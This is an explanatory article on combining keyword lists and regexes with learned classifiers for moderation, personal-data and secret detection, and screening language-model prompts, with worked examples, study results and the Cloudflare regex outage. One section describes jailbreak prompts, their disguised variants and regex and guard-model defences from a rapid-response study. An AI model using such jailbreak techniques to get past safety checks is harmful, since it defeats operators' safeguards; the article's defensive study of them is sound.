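# Keyword and Regex Filters Alongside Learned Content Classifiers

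## Keyword filters, regular expressions and learned classifiers

A keyword filter searches text for words or phrases on a list and acts when it finds one. Forums and chat rooms have used such filters since the early years of the public internet, mostly against swearing, spam and abuse. Many services now also use a learned classifier, a model trained on examples that scores how likely a text is to break a policy. Services often run the keyword filter first and then the classifier. Platforms use the two together to moderate posts and chat, applications use them to screen a language model's inputs and outputs, and developers use them to filter the text on which they train a language model.

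The list layer consists of rules. Each rule is a fixed condition that either matches a text or does not. People usually write the rules, though a model can generate them. A text that a rule matches is called a hit, whether or not the rule should have matched it.

### Two rules and three messages

Suppose that a chat service bans threats and also wants to keep payment card numbers out of its public channels. Its moderators start with one keyword rule, which matches the whole word "kill" in capitals or small letters. Three messages arrive:

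- "I'll kill you if you come back here."
- "How do I kill a frozen process on Linux?"
- "Send the refund to 4532-1234-5678-9010."

The program checks each message for the one four-letter word on its list and finds it in the first two. It checks nothing else, so it treats a threat and a request for technical help the same way. The third message passes.

No list could hold every card number, so the moderators' second rule is a regular expression, or regex, a short formula that describes a set of strings. Theirs is `\d{4}-\d{4}-\d{4}-\d{4}`, where `\d` stands for any digit, `{4}` means four in a row, and the hyphen stands for itself. It matches the third message, but it would also match a parcel number with the same layout, and it would miss the card number if the customer typed spaces. Replacing each hyphen with `[- ]`, which allows either a hyphen or a space, fixes the problem with spaces,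 but the regex would still miss sixteen digits typed without a break. Matching too much can be worse than matching too little. Discord, a chat platform whose AutoMod tool lets each community's moderators write their own rules, warns them that a faulty regex could stop every member from posting acceptable messages.

Even a plain keyword filter requires deciding how much of a word must match. Discord's developer reference page, *Auto Moderation*, lists four options: a whole word, the start of a word, the end of a word, or a string anywhere in the text. With the last option, the keyword "ana" matches "bananas" (Discord's example), and "kill" would match "skill".

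This kind of matching caused the best-known failure of keyword filters, the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996, RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on the dangers of computer systems, reported that the internet provider AOL would not register Doug Blackie as a customer because the name of his home town, Scunthorpe in England, contains an obscene word. The program accepted "Sconthorpe". According to Tedium (2016), an AOL spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town while it worked on a fix. People have used the name for such wrongful matches ever since.

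A learned classifier scores the same three messages without a list. It might give the threat 0.96. The Linux question might get 0.02, because "kill" beside "process" was nearly always harmless in the training examples. The operator picks a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and acts on everything above it. A classifier trained to detect threats would give the card number a low score, but one trained to detect personal data should flag it, with or without hyphens.

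Such a detector needs surrounding text, unlike a regex, which gives the same answer for a string of digits in any sentence. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* ("PII" is personally identifiable information) describes the detector as probabilistic and advises customers against submitting single words or short phrases, since the same digits may be an encryption key in one sentence and a user ID in another.

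A guard model is a learned classifier, usually itself a language model, that screens the prompts to another model or the outputs from it. It can also take the earlier turns of the conversation and a written policy as input, and it returns a verdict, often with the name of the category that the text falls under. Given the Linux question, it should return "safe". Models of either kind are most useful for texts that contain no suspicious words. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite the sentence "I haven't had an intelligent conversation with a woman in my whole life" as the kind of implicit abuse that handcrafted rules can hardly deal with. Nobody would put any of those words on a keyword list. Models also get such cases wrong, and their errors are harder to predict than those of a keyword filter.

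### Where the rules run and what a hit sets off

On a platform for posts or chat, the rules can run after a user sends a message but before anyone else sees it. Discord's AutoMod works this way, and moderators can also apply it to members' usernames and nicknames.

An application built on a language model can check the prompt before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the user. The content filter in LiteLLM, gateway software that passes requests from applications to language models, can run at either point. It can also check an answer piece by piece while the model is producing it. Text can also leave the model through calls to outside tools, which AWS's sensitive information filter does not examine. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that saves files, the address goes through unmasked.

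The developer filters training data much earlier, running the rules over stored documents before training begins, so no user is waiting for an answer. A wrongful match is also unlikely to draw complaints, because the writer of a web page seldom learns that the developer has left it out.

Operators choose what happens after a match separately from the rule itself. The bluntest action is to block. On Discord, the message never appears and its sender gets a private notice. In LiteLLM, the request fails with an error that names the pattern. Masking removes only the matching part. If a user of an application behind LiteLLM types "Contact me at john@example.com", the model can receive the sentence with a tag in place of the address. On AWS, even when text is masked, the logs keep the original if the customer has turned on logging of model requests.

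Other actions leave the text unchanged or let somebody else decide. Wikipedia's edit filters can warn an editor, tag an edit or disallow it. Video makers on YouTube can keep a list of blocked words, which YouTube's *Learn about comment settings* describes as a way to hold additional comments for review before they appear. Discord can alert a community's moderators and put the sender in "time out", which temporarily stops them from posting.

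Escalation means sending a text to a check that takes more compute or labor, such as a guard model or a human reviewer, instead of deciding immediately. In log-only mode, the rule runs on live traffic and the system records the hits without acting on them. LiteLLM has such a mode, and AWS lets customers set a filter to only report what it detects. For training data, the options are to drop the document, cut a passage or attach a label.

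The harm from a false positive therefore depends heavily on what the filter does with a match. If the keyword "kill" blocks the request, the person with the frozen computer gets no help, but if it escalates the request, the service runs one more check and the question probably gets through.

### Counting right and wrong hits

To judge a rule, its operator needs a sample of messages that people have labelled as violating or harmless. For example, a sample of 10,000 messages might contain 100 violations, and the rule might match 40 messages, 30 of which are violations.

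| | Rule hits | Rule does not hit | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating messages | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged texts that break the policy, is 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall, the share of violating texts that the rule flags, is 30 of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the rule flags, is 10 of 9,900, or about 0.1%. If the rule blocks the texts it flags, blocking those ten harmless texts is called overblocking.

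The same rule can look good or bad depending on which of these figures is used. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it flags only one harmless message in a thousand. A moderator who reviews its matches finds that one in four is a mistake, and a user who reports abuse finds that it missed 70 of 100 violations. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure here, because the rule is right about 9,920 of the 10,000 messages, or 99.2%, while a rule that never matched anything would score 99%.

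The reason is the base rate, the share of all messages that break the policy, which is 1% in this sample. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the operator moves the rule to a community where only 10 in 10,000 messages break the policy, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same. The rule now catches 3 violations and still flags about 10 harmless messages, so its precision falls from 75% to roughly 23%. An operator can therefore infer little about precision on another platform from a figure measured on one platform, or on a test set in which half the examples are abusive, without knowing the base rates.

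The same measures apply to a classifier, but its operator can set the threshold anywhere along a range, raising it to get fewer wrongful hits or lowering it to catch more violations. A plain keyword rule has no threshold, so changing its results means editing the rule. Some products add a coarse substitute. In LiteLLM, the author of a list can grade each keyword as high, medium or low in severity, and the operator chooses the lowest grade the filter should block.

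### Lists and models in the same product

Commercial moderation software has combined the two methods for years. In a 2023 paper on testing such software, Wang and colleagues described the typical product as a hybrid of neural network models and predefined rules. They wrote that the networks take context into account, while the rules make it easy to add whatever a particular customer wants. Their example is Baidu, a Chinese company that used a deep neural network together with a huge list of banned words. The description rests on the companies' own technical documents, which are good evidence that the lists existed but don't show how many violations the lists caught that the networks would have missed.

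Current products for language models still use word lists. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, each with an adjustable strength. It also describes word filters, which look for exact matches with a customer's own list or a ready-made list of profanities. Customers can add regexes for things like booking numbers.

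LiteLLM's content filter matches text using only keywords and regexes, and does so locally without calling another service. It comes with patterns for US social security numbers, email addresses, payment cards and access keys, and keyword lists for subjects such as self-harm, violence and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Customers can add to both. One sample regex in the documentation, `\b[A-Z]{3}-\d{4}\b`, is meant to match employee numbers made up of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, with `\b` marking the edge of a word. With this regex, the filter would mask "ABC-1234" as intended, but also the date "MAY-2026".

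LiteLLM recommends its rule-based filter for detecting sensitive information when a machine learning model is not needed. For bias and discrimination, LiteLLM says that rules catch explicit language but may also match legitimate discussion, and it suggests adding an AI-based guardrail when the stakes are high.

That advice doesn't address how much the rules add once the model is in place. The 75% and 30% in the table are for a rule working alone. If a classifier would have caught 29 of the same 30 violations, the rule adds only one, and the operator has to weigh that one against the harmless messages that only the rule blocks. This balance is the rule's marginal contribution, which precision and recall don't measure.

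## Choosing the jobs that suit a rule

How much a rule adds depends first on the job its operator gives it. Rules suit violations that somebody could write down as a pattern of characters without knowing the context. One way to check is to cover everything in a message except the characters the rule would match, and ask whether a moderator could still tell that the message breaks the policy. The moderator usually could if the match were a payment card number, but not if it were the word "kill".

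Rules work well for card numbers, many access keys, and any named topic that a short list of words covers. They work poorly for implied insults and hate. A rule also suits a newly seen attack on a language model for as long as the attackers keep copying one another.

### Card numbers and the Luhn checksum

The regex for card numbers in the opening example also matched parcel numbers with the same layout. A program can rule out most of those, because the last digit of a card number depends on all the others. Card issuers calculate it with a formula that the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn designed to catch typing mistakes. Take 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use for testing:

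1. Leave the last digit alone and, moving left, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Where doubling gives a two-digit number, add its digits together, so that 14 would become 5. That never happens with this number.
3. Add up all sixteen results. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22 and the eight untouched 1s give 8, which makes 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of ten. This one passes.

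The number in the refund message, 4532-1234-5678-9010, fails the Luhn check because its Luhn sum is 66, which is not a multiple of 10. No bank could have issued it. Changing the last digit from 0 to 4 would make it pass.

For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits passes the Luhn checksum, so about one in ten sixteen-digit strings unrelated to cards will pass by chance. Suppose a support channel receives 50 real card numbers a month and 1,000 order numbers of the same length. The regex alone flags all 1,050, and its precision is about 5%. With the checksum, it flags the 50 cards and about 100 order numbers, and precision rises to 33%. The one-in-ten rate doesn't apply to other numbers that use Luhn's formula, including many government identification numbers, because a valid one of the right length would always pass.

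The check also lowers recall somewhat. If a customer mistypes one digit of a real card number, the checksum fails and the filter lets the message through with fifteen correct digits. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which describes a learned detector for twelve kinds of identifier, therefore counts anything a writer presents as a card number, valid or not. It leaves the checksum to a fixed program run afterwards, on the grounds that validity rules differ between countries and change over time.

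An operator can also keep both versions of the rule. The system in *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which hides personal data in prompts, has a card recogniser that applies Luhn's formula alongside looser patterns that accept any string of the right length. The looser patterns have lower scores. An unbroken run of digits gets 0.50, and groups of four get 0.60 because ordinary numbers seldom have those separators. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, also scores regex matches, giving them 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that these scores are weights somebody chose rather than probabilities.

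### Regexes against learned detectors for personal data

Measurements from 2026 mostly support the test, since regexes did well on identifiers with a rigid format but could not find unfamiliar names. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of removing personal data from a prompt before it reaches a language model, using 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 items to remove. Regexes, combined with a search for the applicant's own name, which the system already knew, removed 800 items (88.9%). They caught every email address, phone number, street address, postcode and date of birth, but missed all 100 names of the applicants' references, because a name like "Greta Fontaine" has no format to match. The three designs that included a learned name detector caught all 900 items.

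The 88.9% is eight items in nine, since each résumé had nine and the one missed was a reference's name. The rate would be lower in a document that mentioned more strangers. The perfect scores are also unsurprising, because a generator wrote every résumé to the same layout, in formats that the patterns covered. Two details of the design generalize better than these scores. The pattern for dates of birth matched a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", which left employment dates alone. A regex can use context in this way when the context is a fixed string. The learned detector also needed a word list, because it mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

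Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used messier text: 560 synthetic examples, mostly in English, with typos, shorthand, missing punctuation or a second language mixed in. They compared Presidio, which uses regexes for structured identifiers and a learned model for names, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that received instructions but no examples. These are the shares of identifiers that each one found:

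| Identifier | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| US social security number | 100% | 92.2% |
| IP address | 100% | 86.3% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 98.9% |
| Email address | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 76.3% | 100% |
| Payment card number | 70.0% | 54.3% |

The regexes did best on data with a fixed format. They missed phone numbers with extensions and card numbers with odd spacing, and they could not detect email addresses spelled out with "at" and "dot". The model found every phone number but did poorly on card numbers, largely because it labelled them as social security numbers. That error wouldn't matter in an application that masks both.

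Presidio found every date of birth, but its precision on them was only 49.2% because its recogniser accepted almost anything that looked like part of a date, including the number 6574. Across all the types that each system supports, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same recall (78.0% and 78.7%), but Qwen2.5-3B's precision was 92.0% against Presidio's 74.4%. Qwen2.5-3B was two years old by then and tiny by current standards, so its misses on social security numbers don't establish a limit on what models can do.

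Some identifiers have no format for a rule to match. *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of test data for PII detectors, lists job titles in running prose and usernames in log files among the items that rule-based systems miss.

### Access keys and other secrets

An access key is a string that a program presents to prove it is allowed to use a service. Some keys have a format that nobody types by accident. For example, a key for the email service SendGrid begins with "SG." and continues with runs of 22 and 43 permitted characters. Other keys are just 32 random-looking characters and resemble many harmless strings. Most measurements here come from tools that scan code for leaked keys, but chat services and language model gateways that block keys use the same kind of pattern.

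Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, compared nine scanners on 194 real credentials that one organisation's web applications had exposed. SecretFinder, which includes some very general patterns, found 63 of them and raised 1,402 false alarms, a precision of 4.3%. Its patterns matched file fingerprints and internal labels, which are everywhere in finished web code. TruffleHog, which adds further checks such as how random a string looks, found 71 with only 8 false alarms, so SecretFinder's broad patterns had not given it better recall. Both tools missed all 54 keys for one Microsoft service because their rule libraries had no pattern for them. They also missed all three plain passwords, which have no standard shape. The overall ranking deserves little weight, because all the data came from one organisation and Gorijala's own scanner scored highest. That conflict of interest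 has less effect on the comparison between SecretFinder and TruffleHog.

When a pattern has to be broad, a model can separate the real matches from the false ones. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, using an existing benchmark built by running 761 regexes over 818 public code repositories. Manual review had found 15,084 real secrets among the regexes' 97,479 candidates, a precision of 15.5%. The researchers gave language models each candidate with a 200-character window of the surrounding code. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o reached 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall on a test set in which half the candidates were real. If only 15.5% were real, as in the full benchmark, the same error rates would give a precision of about 72%, still far better than the regexes alone.

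A smaller model that the team trained for the task did better, with an F1 score of 0.985. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. No model in this arrangement can recover a secret that all 761 regexes missed, because that secret never reaches the model.

A regex can be hard to get right even when the format is exact. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from the patterns in Mishra's own scanner and placed them in different surroundings, such as quotation marks or a settings file. Detection stayed above 99.7% in ten kinds of surroundings but fell to 52.3% when the key ended in a hyphen. The cause was `\b`, which marks the edge of a word. It treats letters, digits and underscores as parts of words but not hyphens, so it finds no edge between a final hyphen and a quotation mark. Five rules had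 this fault. It matters less in practice than the 52.3% figure suggests, because one common kind of key never ends in a hyphen and another does so once in 64 times. But Mishra's first repair, which looked sensible, stopped two of the rules from catching keys they had caught before. Gitleaks, one of the two outside scanners in the study, had a different fault involving the character after the key.

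### A named topic or phrase

People who want to avoid all mention of a particular event can usually list the words that identify it, but they can't do that for a broad category like "violence". Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, measured how well ordinary people do with rules and with learned classifiers. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, and asked them to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral.

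Each participant first marked 100 real comments from such videos as "keep" or "remove". They then built a filter with each of three tools, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- With the rule tool, they listed words and phrases and combined the lists into conditions, including exceptions. The tool suggested similar phrases and could catch spelling variants.
- With the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments in plain language, could add examples, and left the decision to GPT-4.
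- With the labelling tool, they marked more comments as "keep" or "remove", and a small classifier learned from their choices.

The researchers scored each filter against the labels of the person who built it. This mattered because participants' preferences differed. On half the comments, at most 75% of participants held the majority view.

Rules and prompts had similar precision. The estimated difference was 0.023 in favour of rules, with a standard error of 0.040, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from ten points in favour of rules to five points in favour of prompts. Recall was 0.232 lower with rules. This gap was 0.277 after five minutes, when the prompts were already within 5% of their best F1 score, and it shrank as participants added more words to their rules. It is unclear from the experiment whether a moderator who maintained a list for months would close the remaining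 gap.

The prompts had higher recall, but overall accuracy was almost identical for the two tools. Participants had marked an average of 35 comments in 100 for removal, so the extra recall amounts to about eight more unwanted comments removed per 100. For accuracy to stay level, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the prompts were removing more comments in general rather than better distinguishing unwanted comments from wanted ones.

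Participants found rules easiest when they had a specific topic or event in mind. One would have used the rule tool only for a personally distressing subject, such as a bombing, and would have needed just a few words for it. Some also liked that the tool showed which phrase had caused a comment to be removed. The prompt tool's decisions were harder to understand. It removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and it sometimes kept a comment that the participant had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove. Several participants ended up writing prompts that were little more than lists of words. When asked which tool they would use in real life, participants did not significantly favor any one tool.

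Participants had trouble writing rules for general policies. One could think of words for profanity but not for violence. Another wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations, and wrote one list of attacks and another of organisations. The rule could not specify that the attack had to be aimed at the organisation, so a comment could match both lists without attacking any organisation.

These results concern students, comments in English and a single political subject. The researchers also picked the comments so that about half would count as toxic, so the precision of all three tools would be lower in an ordinary comment section. The GPT-4 version dates from late 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer of the odd mistakes, while a word list would perform as it did then.

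### Implied insult and hate

The remark about never having had an intelligent conversation with a woman fails the test because the insult depends on what the reader infers.

A test in *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a word list misses when harm takes many forms. Lattice is a system in which a language model writes moderation policies in plain language, tries them on labelled conversations and revises them. The team compared it with a fixed keyword list, which included words such as "suicide", "kill", "violence" and "abuse", and with two existing products, Meta's guard model Llama Guard and Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-4o mini for its decisions.

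The test set came from ProsocialDialog, a public collection of 58,000 English conversations annotated for safety. The team discarded ambiguous cases and tested on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. The last column of the table is a recalculation that keeps each system's error rates but assumes only 1% of conversations are harmful.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision at 1% harmful |
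|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword list | 95% | 32% | 48% | about 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98% | 50% | 66% | about 33% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 87% | about 4% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91% | about 8% |

The keyword list found roughly 104 of the 326 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged five or six harmless ones. Llama Guard had higher precision and recall than the list. NeMo Guardrails and Lattice found nearly three times as many harmful conversations as the list, but they also flagged far more harmless ones. If only 1% of conversations were harmful, more than nine in ten of their flags would be mistakes.

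Discarding the ambiguous cases probably raised all four systems' scores, since moderators disagree on those conversations. The keyword list was a simple baseline, not one that moderators had built up over years, and a longer list would have found more. But the harmful half included illegal acts and unsafe advice, which are more likely to contain a telltale word than an implied insult is, so 32% may be too high for insults alone. The team scored each system separately, so the table doesn't show whether the keywords caught anything that the learned systems missed.

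### A newly seen attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. When one starts to spread, many people paste it with few changes, so for a while the operator can describe it as a pattern of characters. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing only a few examples of an attack. The models they studied are now old, but their comparison of regexes with a guard model is still useful.

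The study used six known jailbreak strategies. One language model took the observed examples and produced up to 1,000 variations for each strategy. Another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to write a regex for every example and variation. A program checked that each regex ran, matched the attack it was meant for and matched none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If a regex failed, the program sent Claude the reason, including any harmless prompt the regex had matched, and Claude had up to five attempts. The defence blocked any prompt that matched at least one of the regexes that passed.

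With a single example of each strategy, the regexes cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, averaged over three target models. A guard model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on the same material cut the rate more than 240-fold. The two differed most on altered attacks, which kept the basic strategy but changed its form, for instance by disguising the spelling. The regexes lost much of their effect on these attacks, while the guard model still cut the success rate more than fifteenfold.

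The variations also helped the guard more than the regexes. Adding all of them cut the success rate of attacks on the guard from 12% to about 1.3%, but only halved the rate for the regexes. This is probably because a classifier can learn what a thousand examples have in common, while a new regex mostly covers the example that prompted it.

All the defences refused more harmless prompts than before. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, but Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection they used for the test. The regex method also needed a regex for each of 5,000 to 6,000 examples, and somebody would have to review and eventually retire them all.

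The usual argument for a rule in an emergency, that it can go live at once while a classifier needs retraining, is weaker when retraining is quick or unnecessary. Peng and colleagues didn't report how long either defence took to prepare, but their guard needed only one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, which suggests that retraining need not take long. Later systems can skip it. Lattice built its first set of policies from 100 labelled conversations in 46 minutes, for about $20. In a second experiment, Broadhurst and colleagues had it look for conversations that a general safety check flagged but its own policies missed. It found eight, generated 24 test cases from them and made five changes to its policies, all edits to written instructions. Its F1 score on conversations about ethics rose from 86% to 93%. An operator whose guard model reads a written policy can likewise add a sentence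 about a new attack in about the time it takes to write a regex.

The effect of that sentence is harder to predict. Some participants pasted in an unwanted comment and still saw it. A regex written for a circulating prompt will stop every exact copy, so it is most useful in the first hours of an incident, while somebody tests the change to the guard. Even then, the operator is reacting to attacks that have already succeeded, and Peng and colleagues caution against relying on this approach alone where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

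## Matching speed, cost and predictability

A plain word list is fast, cheap to run and predictable, which is the usual reason for putting rules before a classifier. But a badly written regex can be slow enough to take a service offline, and some learned classifiers are now cheap enough to screen every message too.

### Thousands of words in one pass

*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a way to search a text for a whole list of words at once. The method first turns the list into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, and then reads the text once from left to right, however many words are on the list. A simpler method compares each word in turn with the text at every position. Its work grows with the number of words times the length of the text, so a list of 10,000 words takes about a thousand times as long as a list of ten. Aho and Corasick used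 their method in a program for searching a citation index at Bell Laboratories.

Their example list is "he", "she", "his" and "hers". Each state stands for the opening letters of at least one of these words, and the program builds the automaton like this:

1. Create a start state, which means that nothing has matched yet.
2. Add the words one at a time, with one state per letter, sharing states where two words begin alike. "He" needs the states "h" and "he". "She" needs "s", "sh" and "she". "His" reuses "h" and adds "hi" and "his", and "hers" reuses "he" and adds "her" and "hers".
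3. Give each state a fallback, for when the next letter fits none of its arrows. This is the longest ending of the state's letters that also begins a word on the list. The fallback from "she" is "he", and from "his" it is "s". From "her" it is the start state, because no word begins with "er" or "r".
4. Mark the states where a word is complete. Two words end at "she", because "he" ends there as well.

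Here is the automaton reading the text "ushers":

| Letter read | State afterwards | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| u | start | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | hers |

No word on the list begins with "sher", so at the "r" the automaton falls back from "she" to "he", which has an arrow for "r". It finds all three words without rereading the text, even though they overlap.

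Each letter takes the automaton at most one letter deeper into a word, and each fallback brings it back at least one letter, so it can't fall back more often than it has moved forward. Reading a text of *n* letters therefore takes fewer than 2*n* moves, however many words are on the list. Building the automaton takes time proportional to *m*, the total length of all the words. Including the time to report *z* matches, the whole job takes time proportional to *n* + *m* + *z*. A moderation service builds the automaton only when the list changes, so the time for each message depends only on its length and the number of matches.

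In the library program, a search using the old method took 0.79 hours of computer time for 15 keywords and 1.27 hours for 24, so a 60% longer list took 61% more time. With the automaton, the searches took 0.18 and 0.21 hours. The program also had to deal with the Scunthorpe problem, since "ion" occurs inside "motion".

### Regexes and backtracking

Some regex engines work much like this automaton, reading the text once and keeping track of every partial match that is still possible. Others use backtracking. They try one way of matching the text and, if it fails, return to the last choice and try another. For most regexes, the user would never notice which kind of engine is running.

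The regex `^(a+)+$` is an exception. The `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text, `a+` means one or more a's, and the outer `+` allows that group to repeat. It matches any text made up entirely of a's, as the simpler `^a+$` does. A run of a's ending in b can't match, but a backtracking engine tries every way of dividing the a's into groups before rejecting it. Three a's can form one group of three, a two and a one, a one and a two, or three ones. *Regular expression Denial of Service*, a page by the software security organisation OWASP, counts 16 paths for four a's followed by a wrong character and 65,536 for sixteen. Each additional a doubles the number, so a message of thirty a's and a b would give the engine about a billion paths to try.

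An automaton-based engine handles the same message in 31 steps. After each a, it records only that the text so far consists of a's, and the b rules out a match. The engine's running time grows linearly with the text's length, although a large regex makes each step slower.

Linear-time engines lack some features, including the backreference, which requires a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. For example, they reject `(.)\1{4}`, which a moderator could use to match any character typed five times in a row. The `\1` is a backreference to whatever the brackets matched. This limitation is one reason backtracking engines remain common. *SoK* (2024), a review of the research on slow regexes, examined the standard engines of nine programming languages. Those of Rust and Go guaranteed linear time, Python's had no built-in protection, and the other six had partial defences, some of which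 the programmer had to switch on. A regex that is safe in one moderation tool can therefore be dangerously slow in another.

Limiting message length helps with the milder cases. One set of attacks that *SoK* discusses needed 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, far more than most chat services accept in one message. But it does little to protect `^(a+)+$`, where a few dozen characters are enough to cause such a delay.

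### An outage caused by one rule

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors, and uses rules to screen incoming requests for attacks. These rules don't moderate what people write, but the layer works in the same way. The company's report, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), explains in unusual detail how one rule took its network down. An engineer released a small change to the rule at 13:42 UTC, and the first alarm went off three minutes later. Processors handling web traffic around the world were running at nearly 100%, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The team switched off the entire rule layer at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the change.

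The damage came from a part of the regex equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, where each `.*` matches any run of characters, including none. Because two of them are side by side, a backtracking engine tries every way of dividing the text between them. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 for "x=xx", 45 for "x=xxx" and 555 with twenty x's after the equals sign. These counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of x's after the equals sign, so a thousand x's would take about a million steps. The count grows much more slowly than if it doubled with every x, but Cloudflare was running the full rule on live traffic worldwide.

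The rule was only in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's name for log-only mode, so it could not block requests. It still had to run before the system could record its matches. Cloudflare had tested the rule, but the tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, not how much processor time they used. An engineer can check a moderation rule's processor use by timing it on long and awkward messages, especially ones that almost match.

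The mistake did more damage because, weeks before, engineers trying to reduce processor use had accidentally removed a protection against runaway regexes. It also spread quickly, because Cloudflare sent new rules to every machine within seconds so that it could respond to new attacks, while it released its other software in stages. Fast release makes rules useful in the first hours of an incident, but it leaves little time to notice a bad one. Afterwards the engineers restored the protection and inspected all 3,868 rules. They also planned staged releases for non-urgent rules and a move to an engine with guaranteed running times, based on a method Ken Thompson published in 1968.

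*Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) also mentions a 34-minute outage at the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in 2016, and notes that many modern engines still backtrack.

### The cost of a million messages

Well-behaved rules take very little time to run. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) timed a system that screens prompts before they reach a language model. The system first checks for signs of particular attacks with a handful of regexes. A small model then turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a classifier scores the embedding. On a T4, a modest data-centre chip, with one prompt at a time, the regex step took less than 0.1 milliseconds, the embedding took 35.3 milliseconds, and the fastest classifier took another 2.3.

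Large language models take longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several of them the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and asked them to judge 4,000 of its posts. They ran the models with downloadable weights on an H200, a far more powerful chip, in batches of 50. The table uses their times for text-only posts, with the full policy in the prompt. The last column is calculated from the time per text.

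| Check | Hardware and batching | Time per text | Time for a million texts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Regexes (Ahmed and colleagues) | one text at a time | under 0.1 ms | under 2 minutes |
| Embedding and small classifier (Ahmed and colleagues) | one T4, one text at a time | 37.6 ms | 10 hours |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (Majumdar and colleagues) | one H200, batches of 50 | 0.11 s | 31 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B (Majumdar and colleagues) | one H200, batches of 50 | 0.87 s | 242 hours |

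If a T4 rents for 50 cents an hour and an H200 for $4, screening a million messages would cost about $5 with the small classifier and about $970 with Gemma 4. Real prices vary, and the small classifier would probably cost less if it processed prompts in batches. Commercial models cost more. Judging the 4,000 posts under the full policy cost $40.68 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $62.65 with GPT-5.6 Terra, or roughly $10,000 and $16,000 per million, although many of these posts included images.

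The filters at these prices are not equally accurate. One version of the small classifier, with almost the same running time, flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a million mostly harmless prompts would produce about 54,000 false positives, which would cost far more than $5 to handle. The regexes in the table look for only three kinds of attack, so they also do less than a full keyword filter.

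For a chat message that nobody sees until the check has finished, the delay can matter more than the cost. The small classifier is usually quick enough. The whole process took 55 milliseconds on average, including overheads, although one prompt in a hundred took about 285 milliseconds or more. Ahmed and colleagues give 255 to 400 milliseconds for the Llama Guard models, probably on a different chip. Large models can be much slower. In *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-v3.1 took an average of 9.7 seconds to judge a text, and 70 seconds when it reasoned at length first. The extra reasoning made it better at applying unfamiliar rules but worse at finding every violation in a text. An operator could accept such a delay when checking posts after publication, but not in live chat.

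These figures exclude the wages of the people who maintain the rules. Cloudflare handled 476 requests to change its rule set in the 60 days before its outage, or about eight a day. A moderation list may need fewer changes, but for many services, paying people to edit the list will cost more than running it.

### Learned checks that run first

Rules are therefore by far the cheapest check, but many operators could afford to run a small classifier on everything. Platforms already do this with material much bulkier than text. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses to moderate videos. The company wanted to judge videos with a model that understands both images and language, but running it on hundreds of millions of uploads a day would have been too expensive.

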